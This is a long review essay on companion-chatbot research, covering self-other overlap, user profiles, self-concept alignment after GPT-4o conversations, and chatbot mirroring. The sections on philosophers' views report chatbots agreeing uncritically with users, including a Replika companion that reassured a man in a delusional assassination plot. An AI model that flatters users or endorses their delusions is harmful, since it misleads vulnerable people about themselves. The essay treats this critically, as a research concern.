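This experiment would be difficult to repeat with a chatbot. Researchers can't give an electric shock to Ellis, the ChatGPT companion Ruth talks to most evenings. They could threaten to delete it, but then Ruth would face a loss of her own. In the original experiment, the friend's shock did the participant no harm, which is why the similarity between the two responses was interesting.

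### A partner without a body

All the supporters in these experiments were human, so any conclusion about chatbots relies on an analogy, which is poor in some respects. Beckes, IJzerman and Tops list what a caregiver's body can offer a frightened child: warmth, softness, arms to cling to and the strength to fight off an attacker. A chatbot has none of these. The way a partner touches someone also seems to matter. *The influence of social signals on the self-experience of pain*, a review of brain-imaging research, describes an experiment in which slow touch from a romantic partner reduced pain but fast touch from the same partner did not, which suggests that knowing the partner was there wasn't enough.

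Yet people can get some of the benefit without being touched. Coan and colleagues cite work in which anxious children responded less to threatening words when a parent was present, and other studies that found similar effects from photographs of loved ones. Laurita, Hazan and Spreng report in *An attachment theoretical perspective for the neural representation of close others* (2019) that thinking about a romantic partner can help people recover after recalling an upsetting memory. Imagining someone may also change how hard a task looks. People generally overestimate the steepness of hills, and more so when they are tired or unfit. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers describe a study in which hills looked less steep to people who had imagined someone supportive than to people who had imagined someone they had a bad relationship with.

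So the supporter does not have to be in the room. But a photograph of Ruth's husband reminds her of a man who has come when she called and could come again. It may comfort her only because he has helped her in person before.

Gross and Medina-DeVilliers suggest that the brain uses past experience to estimate how likely someone is to help. In *Childhood Maternal Support and Social Capital Moderate the Regulatory Impact* (2013), a study of 22 people, Coan, Beckes and Allen found that adults whose mothers had supported them more in childhood benefited more from holding a friend's hand. Ruth has a history with Ellis too, since it has answered every message, at any hour, for two years.

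How much Ellis can help Ruth depends on the threat. When the landlord sends an eviction notice, Ellis can read it, find the deadline and draft a reply, so Ruth is right to worry less. When she hears a noise downstairs, Ellis can suggest that she ring the police, but it can't listen at the door or stand between her and a burglar. If social baseline theory applies to chatbots, and the brain judges well what a partner can do, Ellis should help her much more in facing the landlord than in facing the noise.

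If it helped equally with both, Ruth would be responding to a feeling of company that had little to do with shared resources. That could be dangerous, because people who relax when they trust someone to keep watch are at greater risk if that person isn't watching, as Gross and Medina-DeVilliers point out. The chatbot can't hear the window break, so Ruth might be safer alone and frightened than calmed by it.

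Hornstein (2021) offers another explanation of why loved ones reduce fear, describing people who support us as "prepared safety stimuli". Because such people have helped humans survive throughout our history, we don't easily learn to associate them with danger, and their presence inhibits fear. On this account, whether Ellis resembles a caring person closely enough to set off the same response may matter more than whether it can help, so a warm voice might calm Ruth more than a well-drafted letter would.

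An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers might threaten users of companion chatbots with mild shocks while they exchanged messages with their own chatbot, with an unfamiliar chatbot that gave equally kind replies, or with a friend elsewhere. Other participants would face the same threat while doing a word puzzle or waiting alone. If people's own chatbots helped more than unfamiliar ones, the relationship would be a likely reason. If both helped equally, and more than the puzzle, kind words might be enough.

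### More company or less

Comfort during a shock lasts a few seconds, but over months a chatbot might add to a person's support or replace people who could offer more. Psychologists disagree about whether feeling supported matters more than having company. Coan and colleagues cite evidence that people's health is more closely related to the support they think they have than to the support they actually receive. They also cite a study of older people in which social isolation predicted earlier death better than loneliness did. A chatbot could plausibly make someone feel less alone, but they would still be isolated.

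Two longer studies are relevant, although neither tested how people respond to threats. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 who finished the 21 days, the groups did not differ in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire measure that covers friendships, family and belonging.

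On days 7 and 14, people who had been using Replika were more likely than the word-game players to say that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. The averages were about 1.9 and 1.5 on a five-point scale. By day 21 there was no significant difference. If Replika had satisfied a need for company, we would expect its users to have wanted company less. Perhaps talking to it reminded them of what they were missing, or made conversation in general more appealing.

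Participants who attributed more human qualities to Replika, such as feelings or consciousness, were more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with other people. But they did no better on the social health questionnaire. Both measures are self-reported, so neither is objective. Still, the discrepancy between them is a reason not to rely on users' own judgement of what a companion has done for them.

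The trial is better evidence about trying a chatbot than about having a companion. Four weeks after it ended, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied to a follow-up survey had kept using the app at all, while 40 of the 65 word-game players had kept playing. For most of the Replika users, the chatbot was probably more like the stranger in the scanner study than like the husband.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey, used them more for companionship, or told them more about themselves spent less time with other people in person. Those who spent less time with people had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their well-being a year earlier.

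The associations were small. A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive than another's would be expected to have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact with people. The figures don't really support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reduced contact was the main explanation for the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. The part of the link that did not run through contact was estimated at 0.05 or 0.06, more than twice as large. This estimate wasn't statistically significant, which means only that it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

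Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Character.AI had changed its chatbots in the meantime. A bigger problem is that they asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey. Some users may have seen less of their friends because they were talking to chatbots, while others may have turned to chatbots after their friends moved away, as social baseline theory would predict for people who lack company.

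## How much overlap companion users report

On average, people who use AI for company report about as much overlap with a chatbot as other people report with a friend. The 467 users in Sahandi and Banks's analysis averaged 3.46 out of 7 on the IOS scale, while Gächter's American participants averaged 3.7 for a friend and 5.2 for the person closest to them. The comparison is rough because the samples differed and the chatbot users rated how they felt at that moment. Their average also combines people who felt no overlap with a few who felt a great deal.

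The answers come from a survey in *Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025). Most participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Banks reserved a further 100 places for users of Character.AI and Replika, and found about 20 more on Reddit. Everyone had to name their companion and paste in two conversations with it. About 41% described it as a friend, partner, spouse or sibling, and 31% as an adviser, mentor, teacher or therapist. Only 9% called it an assistant, collaborator or employee.

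### A scale for machine companionship

Banks developed a questionnaire for relationships with machines because researchers had mostly borrowed ones about relationships with people. Banks defines machine companionship as a positive, coordinated connection that develops over time and is valued by the person for its own sake. Participants rated 44 statements about their connection with their companion, and Banks kept the 12 that fell most clearly into two groups.

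One group of statements, which Banks calls "eudaimonic exchange", is about enrichment, for example that the connection is inspiring and "makes me better". The other, "connective coordination", is about togetherness, including mutual care and being in each other's presence. Users agreed more strongly with the enrichment statements (5.32 out of 7) than with the togetherness statements (4.25).

The two scores jointly accounted for 45% of the variation in IOS scores, and togetherness was the stronger predictor. Among people with equal enrichment scores, those one standard deviation higher on togetherness reported about half a standard deviation more overlap. The equivalent figure for enrichment was about a fifth of a standard deviation. This pattern fits self-expansion theory rather poorly, because "makes me better" is the closest of the 12 statements to gaining abilities and perspectives from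 a partner. It fits better with Myers's finding that the circles measure felt closeness.

A second survey of 249 people broadly confirmed the questionnaire's structure. But some of the finer patterns changed, and Banks warns that the relationship between overlap and the two scores may be unstable.

Users with older companions did not score higher on either enrichment or togetherness. That would be surprising if a companion entered the self-concept gradually, but the dates may be unreliable. One participant's answer implied that their companion was 533 months old, or more than 44 years.

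### Five profiles

Sahandi and Banks used latent profile analysis to look for distinct types of user in the same data. The method is like measuring every animal in a field of ponies, donkeys and carthorses, then trying to work out from the measurements alone how many kinds there are. Researchers choose a number of kinds, and software estimates the typical measurements of each kind and calculates how likely each animal is to belong to it. Researchers repeat this with more kinds until an extra one no longer improves the description enough to justify the added complexity.

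Sahandi and Banks formed the profiles using measures of overlap, togetherness, enrichment, practical motives for using the chatbot, and belief that it can feel. They did not use relatedness or loneliness. One standard criterion favoured six profiles, but they kept five because the sixth only split existing groups. They estimate that the method puts about 8% of people in the wrong profile. The table shows the averages, all on scales from 1 to 7.

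| | Objectified-utilitarian | Disengaged-utilitarian | Neutral-utilitarian | Intimate-casual | Intimate-bonded | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 8.3% | 27.2% | 22.2% | 35.9% | 6.5% | 100% |
| Overlap (IOS scale) | 1.00 | 2.28 | 3.38 | 4.58 | 5.69 | 3.46 |
| Togetherness | 1.57 | 2.87 | 4.28 | 5.46 | 6.69 | 4.25 |
| Enrichment | 3.28 | 4.76 | 4.90 | 6.19 | 6.95 | 5.32 |
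| Practical motives | 4.56 | 5.40 | 5.21 | 6.23 | 6.95 | 5.69 |
| Belief that it can feel | 1.13 | 1.69 | 3.43 | 3.36 | 3.94 | 2.78 |
| Relatedness | 2.67 | 3.05 | 4.29 | 5.10 | 6.00 | 4.20 |
| Loneliness | 4.05 | 3.40 | 3.92 | 3.39 | 2.63 | 3.52 |

The roughly 30 people in the intimate-bonded profile reported an average overlap of 5.69, higher than the 5.2 that Gächter's participants reported for the person closest to them. But this comparison favors the chatbots, because it sets the most devoted 6.5% of chatbot users against everyone's closest human relationship, including lukewarm ones. The intimate-casual profile is more informative because it is much larger, and its average of 4.58 falls between the figures for a friend and for the closest person. At the other extreme, nearly all of the roughly 39 people in the objectified-utilitarian profile must have chosen the two separate circles.

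The profiles seem to differ mainly in degree. With a few exceptions, people in a higher profile scored higher on everything, including practical motives. Sahandi and Banks therefore describe a continuum, on which users who find the chatbot most useful also feel closest to it. Ruth, the caretaker whose companion Ellis drafts her letters to the landlord, would not be unusual in valuing both the letters and the company.

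Some of this pattern may come from a tendency to agree strongly with any questionnaire item. The intimate-bonded users averaged 6.95 for both enrichment and practical motives, so they must have chosen the highest answer almost every time, as people with that tendency would. But it can't be the whole explanation, because these users were lukewarm about whether the chatbot could feel.

A bigger difficulty is that Sahandi and Banks's survey can't establish their conclusion that tool use and social connection together "expand the user's self-concept", a continuum they call "self-expansion". They point out that overlap rose steadily from one profile to the next, but overlap was one of the five measures they used to form the profiles, so its rise is largely a result of the sorting. None of the five measures covered how users describe their own traits, abilities or roles. "Makes me better" comes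 closest, but a person could agree with it after learning to cook. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it could not have detected a change in anyone's self-concept.

The role people gave their companion is a more independent check on the profiles because it was not used to form them. Friends, partners and siblings made up 28% of companions in the objectified-utilitarian profile and 65% in the intimate-bonded one. Assistants and collaborators made up 28% and less than 1%, respectively, so the profiles do distinguish between kinds of relationship.

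### Care and loneliness

Relatedness here means how close to others and cared for people feel as a result of talking with the AI. A user's profile accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness but only 4% in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks infer that AI can meet an immediate need for connection without resolving a person's wider isolation.

That may be right, but the wording of the questions would produce a similar contrast. The relatedness questions asked about the effects of talking with the AI and, like the togetherness statements, covered closeness and care, so users were partly answering the same question twice. The loneliness questions didn't mention the chatbot and asked how often in the past two weeks people had lacked companionship or felt left out or isolated.

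The intimate-bonded users were the least lonely, although only their differences from the neutral-utilitarian and objectified-utilitarian profiles were statistically clear. Their chatbots may have made them less lonely, or less lonely people may bond more easily with anyone, including a chatbot.

### Whether the chatbot has to feel

No user profile averaged above the midpoint of 4 for belief that the chatbot can feel. Even the intimate-bonded users averaged 3.94 across 11 questions about capacities such as joy, fear and consciousness. Sahandi and Banks conclude that people can form a deep companionship with an AI, and expand the self, without believing it has feelings.

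An average near the midpoint could mean that thirty people were undecided, or that fifteen were sure the chatbot feels and fifteen were sure it doesn't. Belief in the chatbot's feelings may not be necessary for overlap, but the two tend to occur together. The two profiles with the least overlap also had the least belief that the chatbot could feel. In the earlier analysis of these data, Banks found a secondary pattern in which people who reported more togetherness than enrichment also tended to report more overlap, more belief that the chatbot could feel, and weaker practical motives.

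Manoli and colleagues found a sharper contrast between products when they asked 101 heavy users of Replika and 101 of ChatGPT which pair of circles showed how connected they were to the chatbot. Replika users averaged 4.87 and ChatGPT users 3.47. Replika users also rated their chatbot as far more sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. Of the Replika users, 27.7% thought that some AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users.

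This doesn't mean that Replika itself produces more overlap. Banks found no difference in togetherness between users of dedicated apps and users of general assistants. The two studies probably differ because Banks recruited only people who already used AI socially, whereas most of the ChatGPT users in Manoli's survey treated it mainly as an assistant. Overlap probably depends more on what people want from a chatbot than on which product they choose. Three-quarters of Banks's participants named a general-purpose model, so the five profiles mostly describe people who use an assistant as a companion.

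### Closer than a close friend

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that active Replika users feel closer to their companion than to "even their best human friend". In its first study, 101 users rated eight relationships in random order: a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a favourite brand, a favourite app and their Replika. For each, they chose a pair of circles and said how satisfied they were and how far they could count on the other party when things went wrong.

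Replika ranked above every other relationship except the close family member on all three questions. Because each person rated all eight relationships, the result can't be due to chatbot users choosing circles that overlap more than other people do. But the survey asked about "your close friend", so someone with several close friends may not have rated their best one.

A chatbot can also outrank a friend because the friendship is weak. These participants felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the participants may be more reclusive than most people. Gächter's participants gave a friend only 3.7, so a Replika could score higher than a friend and still score well below a spouse.

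The finding is hard to generalise because of the sample. De Freitas and colleagues recruited from four Reddit forums devoted to Replika, and 72% of participants paid for a monthly subscription. The researchers compared the sample's demographics with those of an earlier study, but people of the same age and sex can differ greatly in how much they love a chatbot. Participants who were in a romantic relationship with their Replika, or who had a lifetime subscription, reported more closeness than others. The researchers reasonably argue that a niche group is worth studying, but their result is best read as a description of enthusiasts.

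Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to the warmer or colder versions of their model for four weeks. People with the warmer versions felt more connected and understood, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot's manner can therefore cause closeness as well as attract people inclined to feel it. Yet this feeling declined by nearly two points a week across all versions, and fastest with the warmer ones. Under self-expansion theory, closeness should grow if the chatbot is becoming part of the self, but a month of scheduled conversations with an assigned chatbot is a poor substitute for a relationship someone has chosen.

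### Resemblance and integration

Researchers who use the circles with chatbots disagree about what the circles measure. De Freitas and colleagues call it closeness, as does *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day study of personalised chatbots. Manoli and colleagues label the answers "similarity to user", although they asked about connection. *AI-Mediated Self* uses the circles to classify earlier research by how far AI has entered people's understanding of themselves. Its scale runs from AI as a separate tool to people being unable to tell their own thoughts from its suggestions, and no users placed themselves on it.

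Marketing researchers have separated two of these ideas. In *AI anthropomorphism and its effect on users' self-congruence and self–AI integration*, Alabed, Javornik and Gregory-Smith (2022) proposed that a humanlike agent can seem to match a person's self-concept ("self-congruence"), and that this match may lead the person to make the agent part of their self-concept ("self–AI integration"). Ruth might find Ellis's dry humour very like her own and still think of Ellis as somebody else. The paper sets out a theory and a research agenda, and does not test whether self-congruence leads to integration.

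Two years later, Alabed, Javornik and colleagues, in *More than just a chat*, used the two ideas to sort interviews with 20 regular users of agents such as Siri, Google Assistant and Replika. They identified four kinds of relationship. In "committed" and "replacement" relationships, people relied on the agent for companionship, personal growth or help overcoming past traumas, and both congruence and integration were high. People in "aspiring" relationships wanted a companion to relieve loneliness or exclusion, but found the technology too limited.

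The "functional" relationship is the most relevant to whether users count a chatbot's abilities as their own. These people saw the agent as an important part of their performance at work, yet they considered themselves separate from it, partly because they feared losing their uniqueness and autonomy. Relying on a chatbot's skills may therefore make some people more careful to distinguish themselves from it. Twenty interviews can't establish how common such people are. The interviews also rely on self-description, and someone who insists that the agent is separate may still overestimate what they could do without it.

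### An experiment on a user's own chatbot

Banks, De Freitas and colleagues, and Manoli and colleagues all measured overlap by asking users about it. None of these surveys included a reaction-time task, memory test or brain scan, all of which psychologists have used to look for overlap between people.

Researchers could adapt the "me / not me" task fairly easily. Ruth would rate herself, Ellis and another chatbot she knows well but doesn't care about, then do the timed part as usual. If Ellis is part of her self-concept, mismatches with Ellis should slow her down more than mismatches with the other chatbot. The other chatbot has to be familiar, because otherwise the delay might only mean that she knows Ellis better. A character from a television series she has watched for years would be another useful comparison.

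The experiment would need many participants because the effect was small even for close friends. A study of thirty devoted users would probably miss it. The experiment would also need traits that users can judge in a chatbot, such as "patient" and "blunt", rather than traits like "athletic", which few users could rate.

A harder problem is that many users have shaped their companion to suit themselves. The task depends mainly on traits that differ between the user and the companion. Users who have made their companion similar to themselves would have few of these, and might show little delay however close they felt. The memory test that Mashek, Aron and Boncimino used may work better for these users, because its results did not depend on similarity.

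If Ruth often misremembered traits she had rated for Ellis as ones she had rated for herself, that would be better evidence of overlap than any pair of circles she might choose, but it wouldn't show that Ellis had changed her.

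## Whether talking with a chatbot changes how users describe themselves

People described themselves as slightly more like GPT-4o after one conversation with it, which lasted nine minutes on average. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, call this self-concept alignment, meaning a shift in people's ratings of their own traits towards the traits of whoever they are talking to. Unlike the surveys of companion users, this experiment asked people to describe themselves before and after the conversation, so it is a much closer test of whether Ruth would take on Ellis's temperament.

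The 92 participants were American adults with an average age of 39, and Li and colleagues did not select them for using companion chatbots. The participants used a slider from 0 to 100% to rate how well 20 traits described them. Twelve traits were desirable, such as "cheerful" and "loyal", and eight were undesirable, such as "stingy" and "hot-tempered". The researchers then randomly assigned half of the participants to chat about personal subjects, such as the accomplishment they were proudest of, and half to chat about impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Everyone chatted for 5 to 15 minutes and then rated themselves again.

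The chatbot had no persona beyond GPT-4o's default manner. To measure its traits, the researchers had it fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers. These averages agreed closely with participants' average ratings of the chatbot (a correlation of 0.95).

### Measuring the gap

Li and colleagues took the gap between a person's rating and the chatbot's on each trait, ignored whether it was positive or negative, and added up the gaps:

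distance = |p₁ − c₁| + |p₂ − c₂| + … + |p₂₀ − c₂₀|

Here p is the person's rating of a trait and c is the chatbot's, both converted to a number between 0 and 1. Identical ratings give a distance of 0, and opposite extremes on every trait give 20.

GPT-4o scored about 0.80 for "enthusiastic", 0.15 for "hot-tempered" and 0.68 for "organized". If we compare only these three traits and Ruth first rates herself 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, her distance from GPT-4o is 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.77. If she later rates herself 0.55, 0.52 and 0.70, the distance falls to 0.25 + 0.37 + 0.02 = 0.64. She has moved 0.13 closer, mostly by rating herself less hot-tempered.

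Among people who discussed personal subjects, the average distance over all 20 traits fell from 4.188 to 3.832. On the 100-point slider, the gap started at about 21 points per trait and shrank by about 1.8. Among those who discussed impersonal subjects, the average distance fell from 4.545 to 4.384, or 0.8 points per trait, but this change was not statistically significant.

These shifts are small. Across both groups, people's second answers differed from their first by nearly 8 points per trait, so most of the change did not bring them closer to the chatbot. In the personal group, 33 of 46 people (72%) said they had noticed no change in their self-concept. Li and colleagues take this to mean that most people were unaware of the alignment, but few people would notice a shift of two points in a hundred, whatever caused it.

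The chatbot rarely told people what they were like. Only 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns explicitly mentioned any of the 20 traits. If the chatbot did influence people, it probably did so through the way it talked. Longer conversations were associated with slightly more alignment, but people could stop after five minutes, and those who continued may have differed from the others from the start.

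### Answering the same questions twice

People's self-ratings can move closer to a chatbot's even if they talk to no one. Suppose Ruth's settled view is that she is 85% sincere, which is also GPT-4o's score. She first rates herself 75 and then, having already thought about the question, 83. She is now eight points closer to the chatbot, but her opinion of herself hasn't changed. Random error tends to widen the gap between two sets of ratings, so the gap shrinks when people answer more consistently.

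In Izuma and Kakinuma's (2025) *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*, participants rated themselves on 60 traits several times, with about ten minutes of arithmetic between ratings and instructions not to communicate with anyone. Their self-ratings still became more alike. Other participants rated how good or bad each trait was, and those ratings also became more alike, even though they had nothing to do with the self.

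This criticism was aimed at *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations* (2024), the human experiment by Christopher Welker and colleagues that Li and colleagues had used as their model. Participants in groups of four talked with one another in pairs, and their views of themselves tended to be more similar afterwards, which the researchers called "inter-self alignment". Pairs whose views converged more also enjoyed their conversation more. But every participant had a conversation, so the researchers couldn't tell how much convergence would have occurred without one.

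*Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma* (Welker, Wheatley and Meyer, 2025) added a comparison group of 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, with no conversation arranged between the ratings. Their self-ratings also converged, but less than those in the original study, though the difference after the original participants' first conversation was small (0.28 standard deviations). The researchers recruited the new group later and could not randomly assign people to it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Human conversation seems to bring people's self-descriptions closer together, but by less than the original comparison suggested.

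Li and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversation. They argue that steadier answers can't explain their result because only the personal group moved significantly. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the impersonal group moved in the same direction, and its change would have been barely significant without the correction for multiple comparisons.

Both groups rated themselves twice, so steadier answers should have affected them about equally. The personal group's ratings moved about one point per trait further than the impersonal group's, a significant difference after the researchers adjusted for conversation length (p = 0.026). One point is therefore a fairer estimate than 1.8 of how much talking about personal subjects added.

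Even that point may have little to do with GPT-4o's personality. The personal questions included what people were most grateful for and what they valued in a friendship. Someone who answered them in a diary might also think a little better of themselves afterward.

### Copying the chatbot or feeling better about oneself

GPT-4o rated itself at least 65 out of 100 on every desirable trait and no more than 17 on any undesirable one. People who came to think better of themselves after talking with it would therefore usually have moved closer to its ratings, just as they would if they were copying it. The two explanations predict different results only on traits where people already rated themselves more favourably than GPT-4o rated itself. On those traits, copying would make their self-ratings less favourable, while thinking better of themselves would make them more favourable.

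Participants' average ratings were clearly more favourable than the chatbot's on the last four traits in this table. The figures cover all 92 people and are out of 100.

| Trait | Chatbot | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Hot-tempered | 14.8 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| Stingy | 9.5 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
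| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Ratings for "generous" and "organized" rose slightly, away from the chatbot, while those for "affectionate" and "loyal" fell slightly, towards it. The averages therefore don't favour either explanation. Ratings for undesirable traits changed more, with all eight falling, by nearly four points on average. People may well call themselves less cranky after a pleasant chat, and they might do so even if the chat was with a friendly neighbour rather than a chatbot.

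Li and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with chatbots that have other personalities. A gloomy, disorganised chatbot would be the most informative, because people who copied it would have to think less of themselves. The researchers also describe the alignment as a short-term shift. Participants did not rate themselves again the next day, whereas the students in the Arons' study of falling in love described themselves repeatedly over ten weeks.

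Li and colleagues' most worrying claim is that the chatbot made its users more alike. Among people who discussed personal subjects, the average distance between two participants, about 1.3 points per trait, fell from 5.319 to 5.065. The researchers warn that because millions of people talk to the same few models, such an effect could make self-concepts less diverse across whole societies.

The statistical support for this is much weaker than it looks. The test treated the 1,035 pairs formed by the 46 people as independent, but each person belongs to 45 pairs, so one person who becomes more moderate can shorten the distances in dozens of pairs at once. Ignoring this greatly exaggerates how certain the result is. Izuma and Kakinuma also found convergence between people without any conversation, and Li and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for the impersonal group, which would have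 shown how much convergence to expect.

### Which of them moved

In this experiment the chatbot's scores were fixed, so only the participants could close the gap. In a real relationship, both people can change. Suppose Ruth rates herself 60 for "hot-tempered" and Ellis 20, and a year later the ratings are 50 and 40. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 10, but only a third of that change came from Ruth's score.

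Chatbots adapt to the users they talk to. In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) gave seven language models a personality test before and after conversations with a simulated user, with 1,000 conversations for each model. The user was another language model assigned a character, such as "Chronically Cynical", and the scenarios included customer complaints and calls to technical support. Chatbots became more agreeable after talking with more agreeable users (average correlation 0.38), and the pattern was similar for conscientiousness and extraversion. Larger models adapted more.

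When the user was emotionally unstable, chatbots tended to become more agreeable, as a tactful person might, instead of imitating the user. Xing and colleagues found no comparable influence of the chatbot's personality on the user, but their users were simulated by software, so the result doesn't show how a person would respond. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* describes similar mirroring in 2,940 simulated conversations with Gemma 2, which had no instructions to mirror anyone.

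Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, studied real people but measured opinions rather than traits. Some of their 266 participants debated a controversial topic with a chatbot that the researchers had set to disagree with them. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position shifted substantially towards theirs. The chatbot had started on the opposite side, so its position had little room to move in any other direction. When the chatbot had information about the participant, both positions shifted more.

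Mirroring may also affect how close people feel to a chatbot. UX Magazine's *Your users know it's a machine* describes three experiments by Castiello and colleagues. In each, about 100 people chatted with two versions of a GPT-4 model that had different psychological profiles, and they felt closer to the version that resembled them. A user may therefore report a lot of overlap with a companion because it has become like them.

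Overlap could still make people more open to change. *The effects of perspective taking primes on the social tuning* cites research in which taking another person's perspective increased overlap with that person, and the overlap helped to explain changes in how people saw themselves. Li and colleagues didn't use the IOS scale, so their data can't show whether the people who felt closest to GPT-4o moved furthest. They found that people who had moved further enjoyed the conversation more and were more likely to feel that they and the chatbot saw the world the same way. But they asked about this only afterwards, and the enjoyment may have come before the change.

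### Users as directors

Many users design their chatbot themselves rather than waiting for it to adapt. For *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help analyse 22,374 discussions from Character.AI's forum on Reddit. They describe users as both performers and directors, who play a part in the story while also deciding who the chatbot should be. They call the platform a "socio-emotional sandbox", where people can try out social roles and express emotions without another person present.

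Ma and colleagues use "identity" interchangeably with "character" or "persona", so this does not show that users are changing who they are. A shy user who plays a starship captain every evening has taken on an identity in that sense, but may be just as shy at work the next morning. To show a change in self-concept, researchers would have to find that she had begun to think of herself as someone who can give orders. Forum posts also come from people who like discussing their chatbots in public, and they contain users' accounts of what they do rather than the conversations themselves.

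A companion that mirrors its user poses a problem for self-expansion theory because it has less to offer that the user lacks. If Ellis has picked up its dry humour from Ruth, it can't give her that humour as a new trait, though it can still give her other things, such as knowledge of housing law. It may also give her more occasions to be funny, so that she comes to think of herself as a funny person. Her self-concept would then have grown to include a trait she already had.

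Mirroring might instead make Ruth more certain of what she already believes about herself. Her trait ratings would stay much the same, but her self-concept clarity would rise, and she might feel that the relationship had helped her. Researchers would have to track her traits and her clarity separately over months to distinguish this from expansion.

People may also resist a description that differs too openly from their own. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account more constructively. Most participants felt less negative emotion afterwards, and the new version was closer to the person they hoped to be. But it felt less true to who they were now and less like their own work. Some saw the AI as a mirror, some as "another self", and others as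 an outsider giving advice. These participants could see every word the AI had changed. An ordinary conversation doesn't show people how their description of themselves has changed, so they may be less likely to object.

### What philosophers expect

Philosophers who write about AI and self-knowledge mostly focus on what a chatbot tells people about themselves. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger starts by observing that other people shape our self-image. For example, someone whose friends laugh at their jokes may conclude that they are funny. Leuenberger then summarises the argument of a journal article, *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), about what happens when the friend is an AI.

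Leuenberger sees benefits in conversations with a companion chatbot. They revolve around the user, so they can prompt reflection much as a diary does. People may find it easier to tell a chatbot about something shameful or traumatic, or about a dull worry they have already described many times. They can also try out parts of themselves that they would hide from others. This could help them notice that they have been deceiving themselves, or become more confident.

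However, a companion is a poor judge of character because it has only the information the user chooses to share, and it tends to agree. Suppose Ruth tells her companion Ellis that she stayed calm with her landlord. Her husband, who was in the room, remembers her shouting, but Ellis has only her account. Leuenberger is also concerned about users who are cruel to their companions. A friend would be hurt or leave, but a companion may tolerate the cruelty, and the user may conclude that such behaviour is acceptable. Leuenberger suggests that companies let users adjust how agreeable a companion is. This might help people who want to be challenged, but those who most need correction seem the least likely to choose a less agreeable companion.

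Other people's reactions pose a further risk. People with AI partners often face ridicule, so a relationship that matters to them becomes a part of their identity that others refuse to acknowledge. They may then feel less at ease with who they are, even if the chatbot never misleads them.

In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) distinguishes knowing facts about oneself from interpreting them and from forming them into a story. She argues that people often work out the story of their lives in conversation. For example, Osler's sister would accept a story in which Osler is the bossy older sibling but would doubt one in which she is the quiet one. A chatbot can also take part in this. If someone describes a hard conversation at work and the chatbot calls them brave, they may adopt an interpretation they wouldn't have thought of alone. Osler thinks this could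 give lonely people some of the recognition they are missing.

Osler has two opposing worries. The first is that users will defer to the chatbot. They may treat its interpretation of their lives as impartial because it comes from a machine, although the model has absorbed social prejudices from its training text, so a gay teenager might accept a conventional account of their own life. The second is that users have too much control and can steer an agreeable chatbot into confirming whatever they want to believe. Osler's example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in 2021 over a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his Replika companion, Sarai, reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed psychosis. The case shows that a chatbot can endorse a user's delusion about himself, but not that it caused the delusion or that healthy users face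 a similar danger.

Both problems could affect the same person. Ruth might defer to Ellis about why she loses her temper, where she has no settled view, but steer it towards her settled view on whether she was right to shout. Which problem happens more often is an empirical question that Osler does not try to answer.

Osler points out that a record of past moods may remind a depressed person that earlier depressions ended, but that years of gloomy records could make it harder for someone who has recovered to see themselves as happy. A companion's stored memories might have either effect. If Ellis's notes still describe Ruth as hot-tempered, Ellis may keep offering her advice about her temper long after she has learned to control it.

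These arguments are about whether people's beliefs about themselves are accurate, which Li and colleagues did not measure. A participant who rated himself less stingy after talking to GPT-4o might have been flattering himself or correcting an unfair opinion of himself. Researchers could investigate this by asking both users and their close friends to rate the user before and after several months with a companion. If Ruth came to see herself as patient and her friends agreed, Ellis might have helped her change or see herself more clearly. If she and Ellis described her as patient but her friends did not, Leuenberger would have reason to worry.

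## Trust, disclosure and reliance

If a companion chatbot has become part of a user's self-concept, we would expect the user to treat it a little more as they treat themselves. They would be more likely to excuse its mistakes, tell it private things and accept what it says without checking. Suppose Ruth has come to see her companion, Ellis, as part of herself. She tends to blame a bad night's sleep when she snaps at someone, so she might make similar excuses when Ellis gives her bad advice. She can think about an embarrassing symptom without worrying who will hear, so she might tell Ellis about it too. And she rarely seeks a second opinion on her own memories, so she might accept what Ellis tells her about tenancy law without looking it up.

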